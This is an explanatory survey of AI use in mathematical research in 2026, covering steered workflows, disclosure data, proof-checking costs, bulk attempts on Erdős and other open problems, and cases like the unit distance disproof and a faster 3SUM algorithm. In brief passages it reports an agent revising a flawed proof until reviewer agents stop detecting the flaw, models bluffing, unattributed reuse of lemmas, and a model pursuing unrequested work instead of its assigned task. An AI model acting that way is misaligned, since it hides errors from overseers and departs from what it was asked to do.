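In most of these reports, a person still chose the strategy. Neckrasov uses AI more than anyone else Understanding AI met at the congress, and pays $200 a month for it. But he has a picture of the project and the methods before he asks for a proof, and he tells the AI which papers to read and which approach to follow. *The Agentic Researcher*, a guide from Berlin written in March 2026 by Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, recommends much the same. It ranks ways of using AI, from none to an agent that works alone for hours or days. Even at the top level, the researcher supplies the initial idea and an outline of the plan, and periodically corrects the agent's course.

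Google designed its AI co-mathematician for this kind of steering. A coordinating agent first agrees with the user on the question. Other agents then pursue several lines of work in parallel, while reviewer agents look for mistakes. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) describes trials by three mathematicians.

Marc Lackenby used an AI system to work on a question about describing finite groups. The four quarter-turns of a square, for example, form a group described by one move, a, and one rule, a⁴ = 1. Without the rule, the group would be infinite. The question is whether every finite group has a description in which dropping any single rule makes the group infinite. The system tried both to prove and to disprove that every finite group does. A reviewer agent found a flaw in one attempted proof, but Lackenby thought the strategy was very clever and knew how to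 fill the gap. After he explained how, the system wrote a complete proof that every finite group has such a description.

Gergely Bérczi gave the system much more to start with. He supplied a note on the background, the known methods and a direction suggested by earlier experiments with AlphaEvolve. Under his conjectures, certain coefficients are positive and form a log-concave sequence, such as 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, in which the square of each term is at least the product of its neighbours. In one line of work, the system computed some cases and found that the conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2. It also found that its first strategy could not work, and then found another. The system produced proofs of two of the conjectures, but people were still reviewing the proofs in detail when the paper came out.

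Semon Rezchikov got an elegant proof of a key lemma, but he also valued learning quickly from the system that one approach led nowhere. He said he could easily have spent a week on that approach, and instead he just moved on. Saving a week on a dead end is worth far more than Gowers's hour, and it supports the view that faster testing makes it easier to choose a route.

These three cases are probably much better than average. Zheng and colleagues thank more than 30 people for testing the system. They report that satisfaction varied and that some users found it less effective for their work. They also write that current models are far worse than people at judging what to do when a plan runs into an unexpected difficulty.

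### From code to proofs

Quanta Magazine quotes Tao as saying that AI became useful for many different tasks in 2025. Reports from 2026 are increasingly about proofs. Pixton thinks that in 2026 some interactions with AI began to improve his understanding of mathematics, though only slightly. Kearns and Roth write that in more recent papers, AI has contributed ideas crucial to the results.

Disclosures in recent mathematics papers suggest that this shift is widespread. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers that appeared on the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026, and used a language model to classify what they disclosed about AI use. The table gives the share of all papers that disclosed each kind of use, and a paper can count more than once.

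| Disclosed use | March | 1–20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Language and formatting | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| Constructing proofs | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| Code and computation | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Literature and references | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Formalization and verification | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Formulating problems | 0.1% | 1.0% |

In March, about twice as many papers disclosed AI help with code as with proofs. By August, far more disclosed help with proofs than with code. Help with formulating problems also grew quickly, but it was still a tenth as common as help with proofs. This fits the view that AI mostly works on questions that people have already chosen, although some authors may not think to mention a conversation that led to a question.

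The count depends on what authors choose to disclose. Only 24% of the August papers disclosed any AI use, while about 85% of respondents to the early-career survey answered a question about which tasks they use AI for. This gap suggests that authors leave a lot out, or that the survey's respondents were unusually keen on AI. Some of the growth since March could also come from authors disclosing more of their use. Jin and colleagues had not finished manually checking the language model's sorting.

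Mathematicians who write about AI are probably not typical of the profession. About 86% of the August papers disclosed no AI help with proofs or other substantive mathematics. Over the whole period, 12% of papers in combinatorics disclosed such help, compared with about 2% in partial differential equations. A combinatorialist's reported speedup may therefore be a poor guide to what an analyst could expect. The fields where AI gets the best results may also be those where problems are easiest to state separately.

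### The cost of checking

An AI proof saves time only if checking it takes less time than finding one. Suppose a lemma takes an hour to prove by hand, the AI answers at once, and its proof is right three quarters of the time, as Kearns and Roth estimate. If checking takes 20 minutes and the mathematician proves the lemma by hand whenever the AI is wrong, the average is 20 + ¼ × 60 = 35 minutes, about 1.7 times as fast as working alone. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 60 minutes and the AI saves no time.

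Checking a model's arguments is often slow. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) collects complaints from 2025 reports, including one in which about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were wrong. Another complaint comes from Dobriban, who began using GPT-5 in October 2025 to revise a statistics paper. According to Dobriban's *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025), the model improved both of the paper's main bounds, starting each time from the existing human argument, but it also glossed over details that sometimes took days to fill in.

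Pixton had a similar experience in 2026, when a model produced a four-step proof using an approach he had suggested. The first step contained a small observation that was new to him. The other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or wrong justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, then gave up and found a better argument himself. He writes that he would have done better to take the observation and ignore the rest.

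Having a second AI check the first helps somewhat. Etingof recommends doing this before reading a proof, but warns that agreement between models is weak evidence because they may make the same kinds of mistakes. Worse, Zheng and colleagues observed that an agent that can't repair an argument sometimes keeps revising it until the reviewer agents no longer detect the flaw, which people then also find hard to spot. For the Banach space results, checking proofs was a bigger bottleneck than generating them.

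### Measured time and output

*The stability conjecture for the Bernoulli problem in dimension four* (September 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of time saved on a whole project. The paper concerns free boundaries, such as the surface of a jet of water. The mathematicians worked for more than a year without AI and produced a 30-page draft with a promising but preliminary strategy. They expected to need at least another year, but with AI models they finished in three to four months. They describe this as a threefold acceleration.

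The mathematicians devised the strategy and did the key computations themselves. The models filled in local details, criticized the argument and worked out how a change in one part of the proof affected the others. If the search for a strategy took 12 months and the second phase would have taken another 12 without AI, then AI cut the whole project from 24 months to about 15 or 16, making it roughly 1.5 times faster. The gain was limited because AI did not shorten the search for a strategy. Including time that AI did not shorten might lower Kearns and Roth's figure too.

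This is still a comparison with a guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken. People are often bad at such guesses, and a proof that seems likely to take another year can be finished in a month. Nobody seems to have timed mathematicians doing research with and without AI.

The closest evidence comes from a small experiment on formalization. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), seven people each translated six written proofs into Lean, three without AI and three with any tools they liked. AI raised the chance of a correct result by about 30 percentage points but had no clear effect on time. People took about 7 minutes longer with AI on average, with a margin of error from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer. The experiment was too small to rule out a large time saving, and it took place before coding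 agents became popular. The participants also started from finished proofs, so they didn't have to find a proof strategy.

Mathematicians posted about 170 papers a day in March 2026 and about 224 a day in the first 20 days of August, an increase of roughly a third, based on monthly totals from Jin and colleagues. Without figures for the same months of earlier years, we can't tell how much of the increase is seasonal. Some of the extra papers may also report results that nobody would have bothered to write up before. One respondent to the early-career survey had a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and thought the results were nice but was not proud of them.

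## Open problems attempted in bulk: how often AI succeeds without guidance

Most mathematicians who report good results with AI chose the approach themselves. Whether a model can find a workable way to break down a problem without them depends partly on how often it succeeds, because a few successes could come out of thousands of attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents "a selection of ten results". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions like these "a numerator without a denominator", because companies don't disclose which problems their models attempted.

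A few projects have counted failures as well as successes, and their success rates range from under 1% to more than half. The rates differ mostly because the projects tried very different problems and checked the answers in very different ways.

### Aletheia: generate, check, revise

Google built its research agent Aletheia on a newer version of Gemini Deep Think, its olympiad model. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a Generator writes a solution, a Verifier looks for flaws, and a Reviser tries to repair them. The loop runs until the Verifier approves a solution or the attempt reaches a preset limit. All three work in ordinary language, without Lean.

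Feng and colleagues separated checking from writing because a model often overlooks a flaw while writing an answer, but catches it when it reads the answer without the reasoning behind it. They suggest this happens because training may reward bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, which scored 96%. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and a little over 82% of those solutions were right, so it solved roughly half of the set.

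### 700 Erdős problems and four new answers

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
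| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New, at least in part | 4 |

The Verifier's standard was much too low, since 137 of the 200 answers had fundamental flaws. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended and that often made it trivial.

That leaves 13. For five of them, Aletheia found a solution that was already in print. For four more, it worked out its own solution, but people later found an earlier one. Only four answers were new, and two of those settled just one part of a multi-part problem. Four out of 700 is about 0.6%, and this may be too high, because someone could still find earlier solutions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the detailed account of the run, at first reported five new answers.

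Three of the four new answers had negligible novelty and one had minor novelty, on the grading scale that the Prague group later borrowed for Bolzano. The experts thought none of them would make a research paper by itself, although mathematicians and AI together later generalized one into a paper.

One of the 13, Erdős problem 397, is almost word for word a competition problem. It dates from 1980, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies it as the third problem on the first day of China's 2012 olympiad selection test. Another was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently by mathematicians who did not know that Erdős had posed it. The site often lists solved problems as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not yet mark as solved.

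Some questions that mathematicians list as open are therefore about the size of contest problems, and skill at contests carries over to them. Deep Think alone, at its olympiad setting, solved 8 of the 13 with about twice the computing power that Aletheia used. But the 13 were a small fraction of the 700, and Feng and colleagues concluded that many of them had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

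Aletheia has done more substantial work. It supplied the overall strategy for a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, and the two mathematicians filled in the rigorous details, the reverse of the arrangement most users describe. But Feng and colleagues write that this paper and two others grew out of lucky outcomes in a wider benchmarking effort, and that Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of the problems in that effort.

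### Harder conjectures, tried again and again

Bloom then chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked them for interest and difficulty, so that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

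The Lean requirement probably lowers the score, because a model may find a correct argument that relies on theorems missing from mathlib. An earlier agent that also had to work in Lean did about as well on easier problems, resolving 9 of 353 Erdős statements that nobody had selected for difficulty.

Adamczewski and Bloom also let GPT-6 Astra try again, often with more money. These attempts were less systematic, but they show whether retrying helps.

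| Conjecture | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 74 | 6 | 6 |
| Erdős 126 | 4 | 4 |
| Erdős 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Erdős 548 | 3 | 1 |
| Erdős 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 |

Of 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had a 7% chance, six successes in a row on the same conjecture would happen less than once in a million tries. So the model solves some of these problems fairly reliably and most of them almost never. This is close to the bad case for a chain of lemmas, in which retries don't help. Retries did add three conjectures to the total, but the whole effort cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the single attempts.

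Nobody told the model how to break down the five conjectures it resolved. The oldest, Erdős 1, dates from 1931 and concerns sets of numbers in which every selection has a different total. One such set is {1, 2, 4, 8}, and another is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers with this property, the largest can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by constructing grids of fractions whose determinants (a standard measure of how much a grid stretches volume) shrink towards zero, then converting the grids into sets. Determinants don't appear in the conjecture, just as a square root of −1 doesn't appear in the statement of the two-squares theorem.

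Bloom later recast the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. The model's six disproofs of Erdős 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments. This is good evidence for the discovery claim, but only for a few of the problems that specialists had tried hard to solve.

### Two hundred conjectures picked at random

Erdős problems are an unusual sample of open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that AI's greatest successes in mathematics have come from them, including the unit distance problem in May 2026. Epoch AI warns against treating them as representative of all fields. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) therefore drew conjectures at random from new papers.

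The researchers collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted on arXiv, mostly since February 2026, and used language models to remove any that were already settled or that the paper mentioned only as background. This left 1,924 conjectures. They then picked 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that a few papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the first attempt at each conjecture. It received the whole paper, could search the web, and had to return a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". If it answered "unresolved", it had to write notes stating the strongest results it had established and exactly what gap remained. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the unresolved conjectures, starting from those notes. GPT-6 Astra Pro tried whatever was left, starting from both sets of notes.

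The prompts for the later attempts describe a method, much the same as the one Pólya recommended to students, but contain no hints about particular problems. The model should isolate the smallest promising lemma still missing and try to prove it. If that lemma reduces to another, the model should try to prove that one too, and if a route fails, it should try a materially different one.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
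|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

Between them, the models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. The median cost per attempt ranged from $0.41 to $1.71, depending on the model.

The number of correct answers is much less certain. A fresh run of the same model reviewed each answer, and 84% passed, or about 105. Jenne and colleagues did not ask experts to grade them, and they warn against reading these figures as the rate at which AI solves open problems. Their caution is warranted because only 6.5% of Aletheia's graded answers were right in the sense Erdős intended, even though its own Verifier had passed them. At that rate, about 7 of the 105 would be right. The newer models are far stronger, so 7 is probably much too low, but the true figure could be well below 105.

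### What the answers consisted of

A counterexample can settle a conjecture without contributing much. The reviewing model judged about 60% of the counterexamples from the two GPT-5.6 models to be "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. It classed the rest as standard constructions. GPT-6 Astra Pro attempted only the conjectures on which the other models had failed, and five of its six counterexamples required a non-obvious choice. Jenne and colleagues report no counterexamples that the reviewer labelled "genuinely novel", though that label was available.

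Some counterexamples only exploited loose wording. One counterexample to a conjecture in number theory was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". Those conjectures were probably just missing a condition, and the models often listed amendments that would rule out their own counterexamples.

Nine of the proofs were for conjectures that someone had settled in a later preprint, and only three of those nine included an independent argument. Others followed quickly from known results, and some looked original to Jenne and colleagues, who weren't specialists in those areas.

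Most answers introduced no new concepts. Of the 125 proposed proofs and counterexamples, 100 contain no definition of the model's own, and the count doesn't show whether the other 25 include the kind of interesting definition Litt was looking for. Most of these conjectures may not have needed a new definition. Papers include many conjectures that nobody has seriously tried to settle, and a good specialist might have resolved some of them in an afternoon.

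### The gaps that remained

If the hard part is finding how to split a problem, a solver that fails should tend to prove the side lemmas and leave the central one open. The unresolved attempts look like this. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's contained at least six statements with proofs, and the median for GPT-6 Astra Pro was eight. Jenne and colleagues found the apparent progress striking. They write that the attempts give the impression that a solution is close, but it isn't clear whether the partial results are useful or even correct.

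The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first prompt told the model to list its strongest results and the remaining gap. A model given that instruction will report lemmas and a gap whatever went wrong. The later attempts are a better test. If the lemmas were real progress, conjectures with more of them should have been easier to finish, but neither the length of an attempt nor the number of statements it proved predicted whether the next model would succeed.

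Some of the notes helped. Seven of GPT-6 Astra Pro's 11 proofs built on the earlier attempts, and the other four took a different approach. In other cases, the model reported that the notes were misleading. One response ruled out a route proposed in both earlier attempts, and another found that the "core perimeter inequality" in the previous attempt was false.

In about four cases out of five, GPT-6 Astra Pro received a list of lemmas and a precisely stated gap and could not fill it. This mostly supports the counterargument. But no expert judged how hard the gaps were, and some may have been as hard as the original conjectures. Others may have required proving a false statement, like the perimeter inequality, and some might have been filled by a longer attempt. Each attempt cost under $2, far less than the ones Adamczewski and Bloom paid for.

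### OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an unprecedented number of mathematical results from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and organized the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

Reports give different totals because they count different things. The release contained 372 results in 722 files, since many results took up more than one paper. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) explains that OpenAI soon removed three papers over a sign error, leaving 719. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total and refers readers to the files.

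*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. By 9 October, OpenAI had Lean proofs of the main results in 300 of the 719 papers.

The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts took about as long, OpenAI used roughly 50 hours per fully solved problem. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Exceptions to this standard procedure included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.

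If one prompt was enough, nobody gave the model a decomposition, and solving 6% of the open problems would be strong evidence for the discovery claim. One result shows what finding a route can involve. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but the same question about fractions stayed open. A natural route was to use such equations to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, because an algorithm for fractions would then yield the impossible algorithm for whole numbers, but nobody could do it. The model's 62-page proof avoids that step. It also depends on two other new results in the release, so some of its lemmas are papers in their own right.

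In October, Balko and colleagues reported 3,800 automated attempts by Bolzano on open questions taken from research papers, this time without anyone steering each one. They found a few hundred solutions and sent them to the papers' authors, some of whom plan to include them in revised versions.

| Problems | Attempted | Resolved | Share | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems (Aletheia) | 700 | 4, two of them in part | 0.6% | Experts |
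| Hard Erdős conjectures (GPT-6 Astra) | 68 | 2 | 3% | Lean |
| OpenAI's list (unreleased model) | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% | Lean, for some papers |
| Questions from papers (Bolzano) | 3,800 attempts | A few hundred | 5–10% | Screening, then sent to authors |
| Random new conjectures (three GPT models) | 200 | About 105 | 53% | The same model |

The highest success rate comes with the weakest check on the answers, and probably the easiest problems. More than half of the answers in the random sample were counterexamples, compared with 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%). People have usually already tried the standard counterexamples on well-known conjectures.

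The low rates mean that the model usually fails to split a problem into parts it can solve, so a person with one particular problem can't count on a solution. They don't mean that AI systems are worse than people at solving open problems. No mathematician has attempted 4,000 of them across many fields, and one who solved 6% of them would be the most productive in history.

### Attribution, errors and the missing reasoning

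In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Huiberts (2026) argued that all of OpenAI's papers would be "easy rejects" at a journal. Huiberts says the papers don't credit ideas properly, contain errors serious enough for a retraction, are very hard to read, and divide 372 results among 719 files. OpenAI also promised code that it didn't include. Huiberts thinks experts would soon have found similar results, with or without AI, and points out that some ChatGPT users had already found some and were writing them up.

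By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs and withdrawn three. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Seventeen proofs is a small number compared with 722 papers, but reviewers had had only four days to check the papers.

OpenAI had conceded part of the criticism in its announcement, where it promised better citations and exposition in future releases and said that it had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians. OpenAI rejected the group's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. In a reply quoted by TechSpot, it said it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to develop better tools.

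The complaint about attribution matters to the discovery claim. If a proof takes its route from an earlier paper without citing it, readers will credit the model with finding a way to split the problem that someone else had found. Jenne and colleagues noticed a similar problem on a small scale when GPT-6 Astra Pro reused lemmas from the earlier attempts without attributing them. This is difficult to check in OpenAI's papers because the company released its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results.

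## Results in which the AI supplied the main idea

It is unclear where most of the ideas in OpenAI's bulk release came from. Three other results from 2026 are easier to examine because specialists have rewritten the proofs and traced the origins of the ideas. In each, a model came up with the approach to the proof, which sceptics had regarded as a job for people.

How impressive it is for an AI to supply the main idea depends on the kind of idea. A *new framework*, such as Grothendieck's, lets mathematicians state lemmas they couldn't state before. An *imported tool* is a known technique that nobody had managed to use on the problem. A *found construction* is a particular object, such as a counterexample, that a solver can reach by trying many candidates, so it could in principle come from patience and luck. Tao said that the most prized problems seem to need a new type of mathematics or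 a new connection between areas, by which he meant frameworks and imported tools.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if none of its members divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 101 to 200, because doubling any of them gives more than 200. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding 1/(a log a) over its members a, using natural logarithms. The total is about 0.14 for the numbers from 101 to 200 and about 1.64 for the primes. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is large, the total can't be much more than 1.

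In retrospect, most earlier work relied on walking down from a number by repeatedly removing its largest prime factor. From 12 this leads to 4, then 2, then 1. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can meet a primitive set, in which no number divides another, only once. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* that this idea, which goes back to a 1935 paper by Erdős, gives an upper limit of about 1.78. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University had lowered the limit to 1.399. He had also found that 1.78 is the true limit if a set only has to avoid pairs that this walk connects, so the walk could never give 1 by itself.

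ChatGPT's proof amounts to using a different walk, based on the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes. The function equals log p at every power of a prime p and zero elsewhere. By a textbook identity, its values at the divisors of n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors 2, 4 and 3 contribute log 2, log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 12. Dividing each value by log 12 gives the probability that the walk divides 12 by that divisor. The walk therefore goes from 12 to 6 with probability 28%, to 3 with probability 28%, and to 4 with probability 44%.

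In the simplest version of the argument, the walk starts at 1 and moves upwards. Alexeev and colleagues show that, with the right odds, the walk passes through each large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n), which is also what n contributes to Erdős's total. The walk still meets a primitive set at most once, so the probabilities of hitting its members add up to at most 1. If all the members are large, Erdős's total can therefore exceed 1 only slightly, as the conjecture says.

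The human input was a prompt from Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university. He gave the problem to ChatGPT in April. According to the instructions quoted in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion thread started by the user pr337h4m, Price told the model not to search the internet, asked for a full proof or disproof, and said that the argument might need novel and creative elements. The model ran for 80 minutes. Specialists then rewrote the proof in terms of random walks. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people who had tried the problem began by translating it into probability, whereas the model worked in the problem's original language and linked it to probability only implicitly.

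Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". In *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao told Scientific American that the problem was perhaps easier than expected, and that everyone who had looked at it had made a "slight wrong turn at move one". Litt, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting".

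Number theorists use the von Mangoldt function all the time, so the idea is best described as a tool borrowed from a neighboring area. It has since grown into something like a small framework. By adjusting the walk, Alexeev and colleagues proved a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had long seen as a master theorem for the area. They also found a short new proof that no primitive set has a larger total than the primes. People did much of this later work; for the theorem about the primes, they supplied the walk and suggested the key inequalities, and the model helped with the proof. But another autonomous run settled a second conjecture from 1966, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next.

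### The unit distance conjecture

If you put n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? A 5 by 5 grid with spacing 1 has 40 such pairs. It also has 48 pairs that are a knight's move apart, at distance √5, so shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 gives 48 unit distances. In larger grids, longer distances can occur between even more pairs. For example, 65 equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65, compared with 8 at distance √5.

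In 1946 Erdős used grids like this to get more pairs than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs is smaller than n to that power once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best known upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

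Erdős's grid is the Gaussian integers, the number system used in one proof of the two-squares theorem. A number is a sum of two squares in many ways if it has many prime factors that split in this system, as 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Erdős used more and more primes within this system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems.

1. Dividing 3 + 2i by 3 − 2i gives (5 + 12i)/13. This lies exactly 1 from zero, because 5² + 12² = 13². In a larger system, one prime can split into f such pairs instead of just one. Choosing a factor from each pair gives at least 2^f combinations, and many more if factors can repeat.
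2. Unique factorization may fail in the larger system, so a combination need not correspond to an actual number. But the class number limits how many kinds of failure there are. By the pigeonhole principle, many combinations fail in the same way, and dividing one of these by another gives a genuine number of size 1.
3. Each number in the system has f positions in the complex plane, one for each way of fitting the system into it. Take the numbers, with a fixed denominator, whose positions all lie in a bounded region, and plot only one position for each. Adding a number of size 1 moves a plotted point by exactly 1.
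4. Suppose this gives n = A^f points with an average of B^f neighbours each at distance 1. The number of unit distances is then about n^(1 + log B / log A). If A and B stay fixed as f grows, with B greater than 1, the exponent stays above 1 and the conjecture is false.

The difficulty is keeping A and B fixed, because the class number and the spacing between the numbers could grow too fast. In the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich found infinite sequences of number systems, called class field towers, in which neither grows too fast. In the simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, although Will Sawin soon raised it to 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026).

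Most people had tried to prove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman was among the few who tried to disprove it, and he looked for a counterexample using many number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a lot of time to explore. Sawin points out a subtler obstacle. The natural first experiment is to replace the Gaussian integers with one other suitable system and keep using larger primes. This gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so early tests give no sign that changing the system could help.

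The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, without human guidance, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the writing. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that it spent most of its time looking for a counterexample, went quickly through a vast range of ideas, and worked out the proof methodically once it reached the crucial one. The model's original version used several primes, and Sawin noticed that one was enough. *Beyond the Library* also describes a 14,831-line Lean proof, which assumes two older results about class field towers.

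The nine mathematicians disagree somewhat about how original the idea was. Shankar calls it ingenious and thinks it shows that models can have original ideas. Bloom was surprised that AI had solved the problem, but a little less so after learning that the solution was a counterexample and, in hindsight, a natural generalization of Erdős's grid. The construction's ingredients already existed. Mathematicians had used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument on class groups. The main novelty was letting the number systems grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

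Melanie Matchett Wood argues that the same experts could have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one. But nobody had a reason to do this. On this account, the model's advantage was that it looked for a counterexample, which is arguably most of choosing a route. Wood adds that the model's paper failed to cite closely related ideas.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

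The third result concerns the speed of algorithms. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 3 and 4 do. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Despite decades of work, nobody had lowered either exponent. Computer scientists therefore hypothesized that the exponents 2 and 3 are the best possible, and used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard too.

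*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes the 3SUM hypothesis using an algorithm discovered by an internal Anthropic model. It lowers the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. In February, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul et al., 2026), which Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT co-wrote, still called the hypothesis a "long-standing barrier". The result's importance is theoretical, since changing n² to n^1.9992 saves only about 1% for a million numbers, and the algorithm's enormous overheads would wipe that out.

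Known reductions turn both problems into one about overlapping sets. The input is N sets on the left and N on the right, all drawn from the same D items, and a list of left-right pairs. The task is to count the items shared by the two sets in each listed pair. If D is 100 and the list contains a tenth of all N² pairs, checking the listed pairs one at a time takes about 10N² steps. Fast matrix multiplication counts the shared items for all N² pairs in not much more than N² steps, but nine tenths of those counts are not needed. To refute the hypotheses, an algorithm had to take substantially fewer than N² steps.

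The model's idea was to take a matrix multiplication algorithm and remove the steps that contribute only to unwanted answers. This doesn't work well with most such algorithms, because each intermediate result feeds into too many answers. The model used an algorithm published by Don Coppersmith in 1982 that repeatedly applies an identity found by Arnold Schönhage. The identity finds all nine products of one number from x₁, x₂, x₃ and one from y₁, y₂, y₃, together with a sum of four other products. It uses 10 multiplications instead of the 13 needed to compute these separately, though its results include harmless error terms.

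More importantly, each of the nine products depends on only one of the ten multiplications, so someone who wants just one product can skip the other nine multiplications. The sum depends on all ten. The full algorithm applies the identity at many levels, which produces a tree of calculations, and it can drop any branch that leads to no wanted answer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that few enough branches remain because the wanted answers share most of them. The simplest version of their theorem requires N to be at least D¹⁸, which is 10³⁶ in the example with 100 items.

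A fast algorithm for the overlap question gives faster algorithms for every problem that reduces to it. Researchers had built most of these reductions to show that the overlap question was hard. But a reduction from 3SUM to the overlap question is also a way to solve 3SUM, and the overlap question turned out to be easier than expected, so one new algorithm sped up dozens of others.

An Anthropic employee had told the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, which relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed the algorithm, which nobody had asked for, in a session that ran to 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) without human input. Anthropic shared the result with Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement. They reorganized the algorithm, replaced the model's own reduction with known ones, and added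 a version that answers questions about pairs not known in advance. An Anthropic model later checked the main results in Lean.

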